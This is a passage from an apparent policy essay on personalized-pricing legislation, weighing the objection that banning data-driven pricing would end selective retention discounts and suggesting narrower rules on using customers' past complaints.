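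The objection about lost discounts is strongest for retention offers. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) accepts that firms shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but objects that the state's bills would also stop them from using it to charge less. However, a firm chooses its standard price, so it can raise that price and then give a discount to customers such as Bea who would otherwise leave. The One Fair Price Act would still allow discounts open to everyone who meets clearly disclosed conditions.

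Even so, a firm that can no longer give selective discounts might withdraw them instead of cutting the price for everyone, and people who now get half off for threatening to cancel would be worse off. New Jersey's ban hasn't started, so there is no evidence from it on which response is more common. Legislators worried about this could allow most personalized discounts and forbid only the use of past complaints, disputes and lawsuits to decide who gets them. This concern doesn't justify allowing contest scores in settlements or refunds, where the customer is asking for money the firm already owes.
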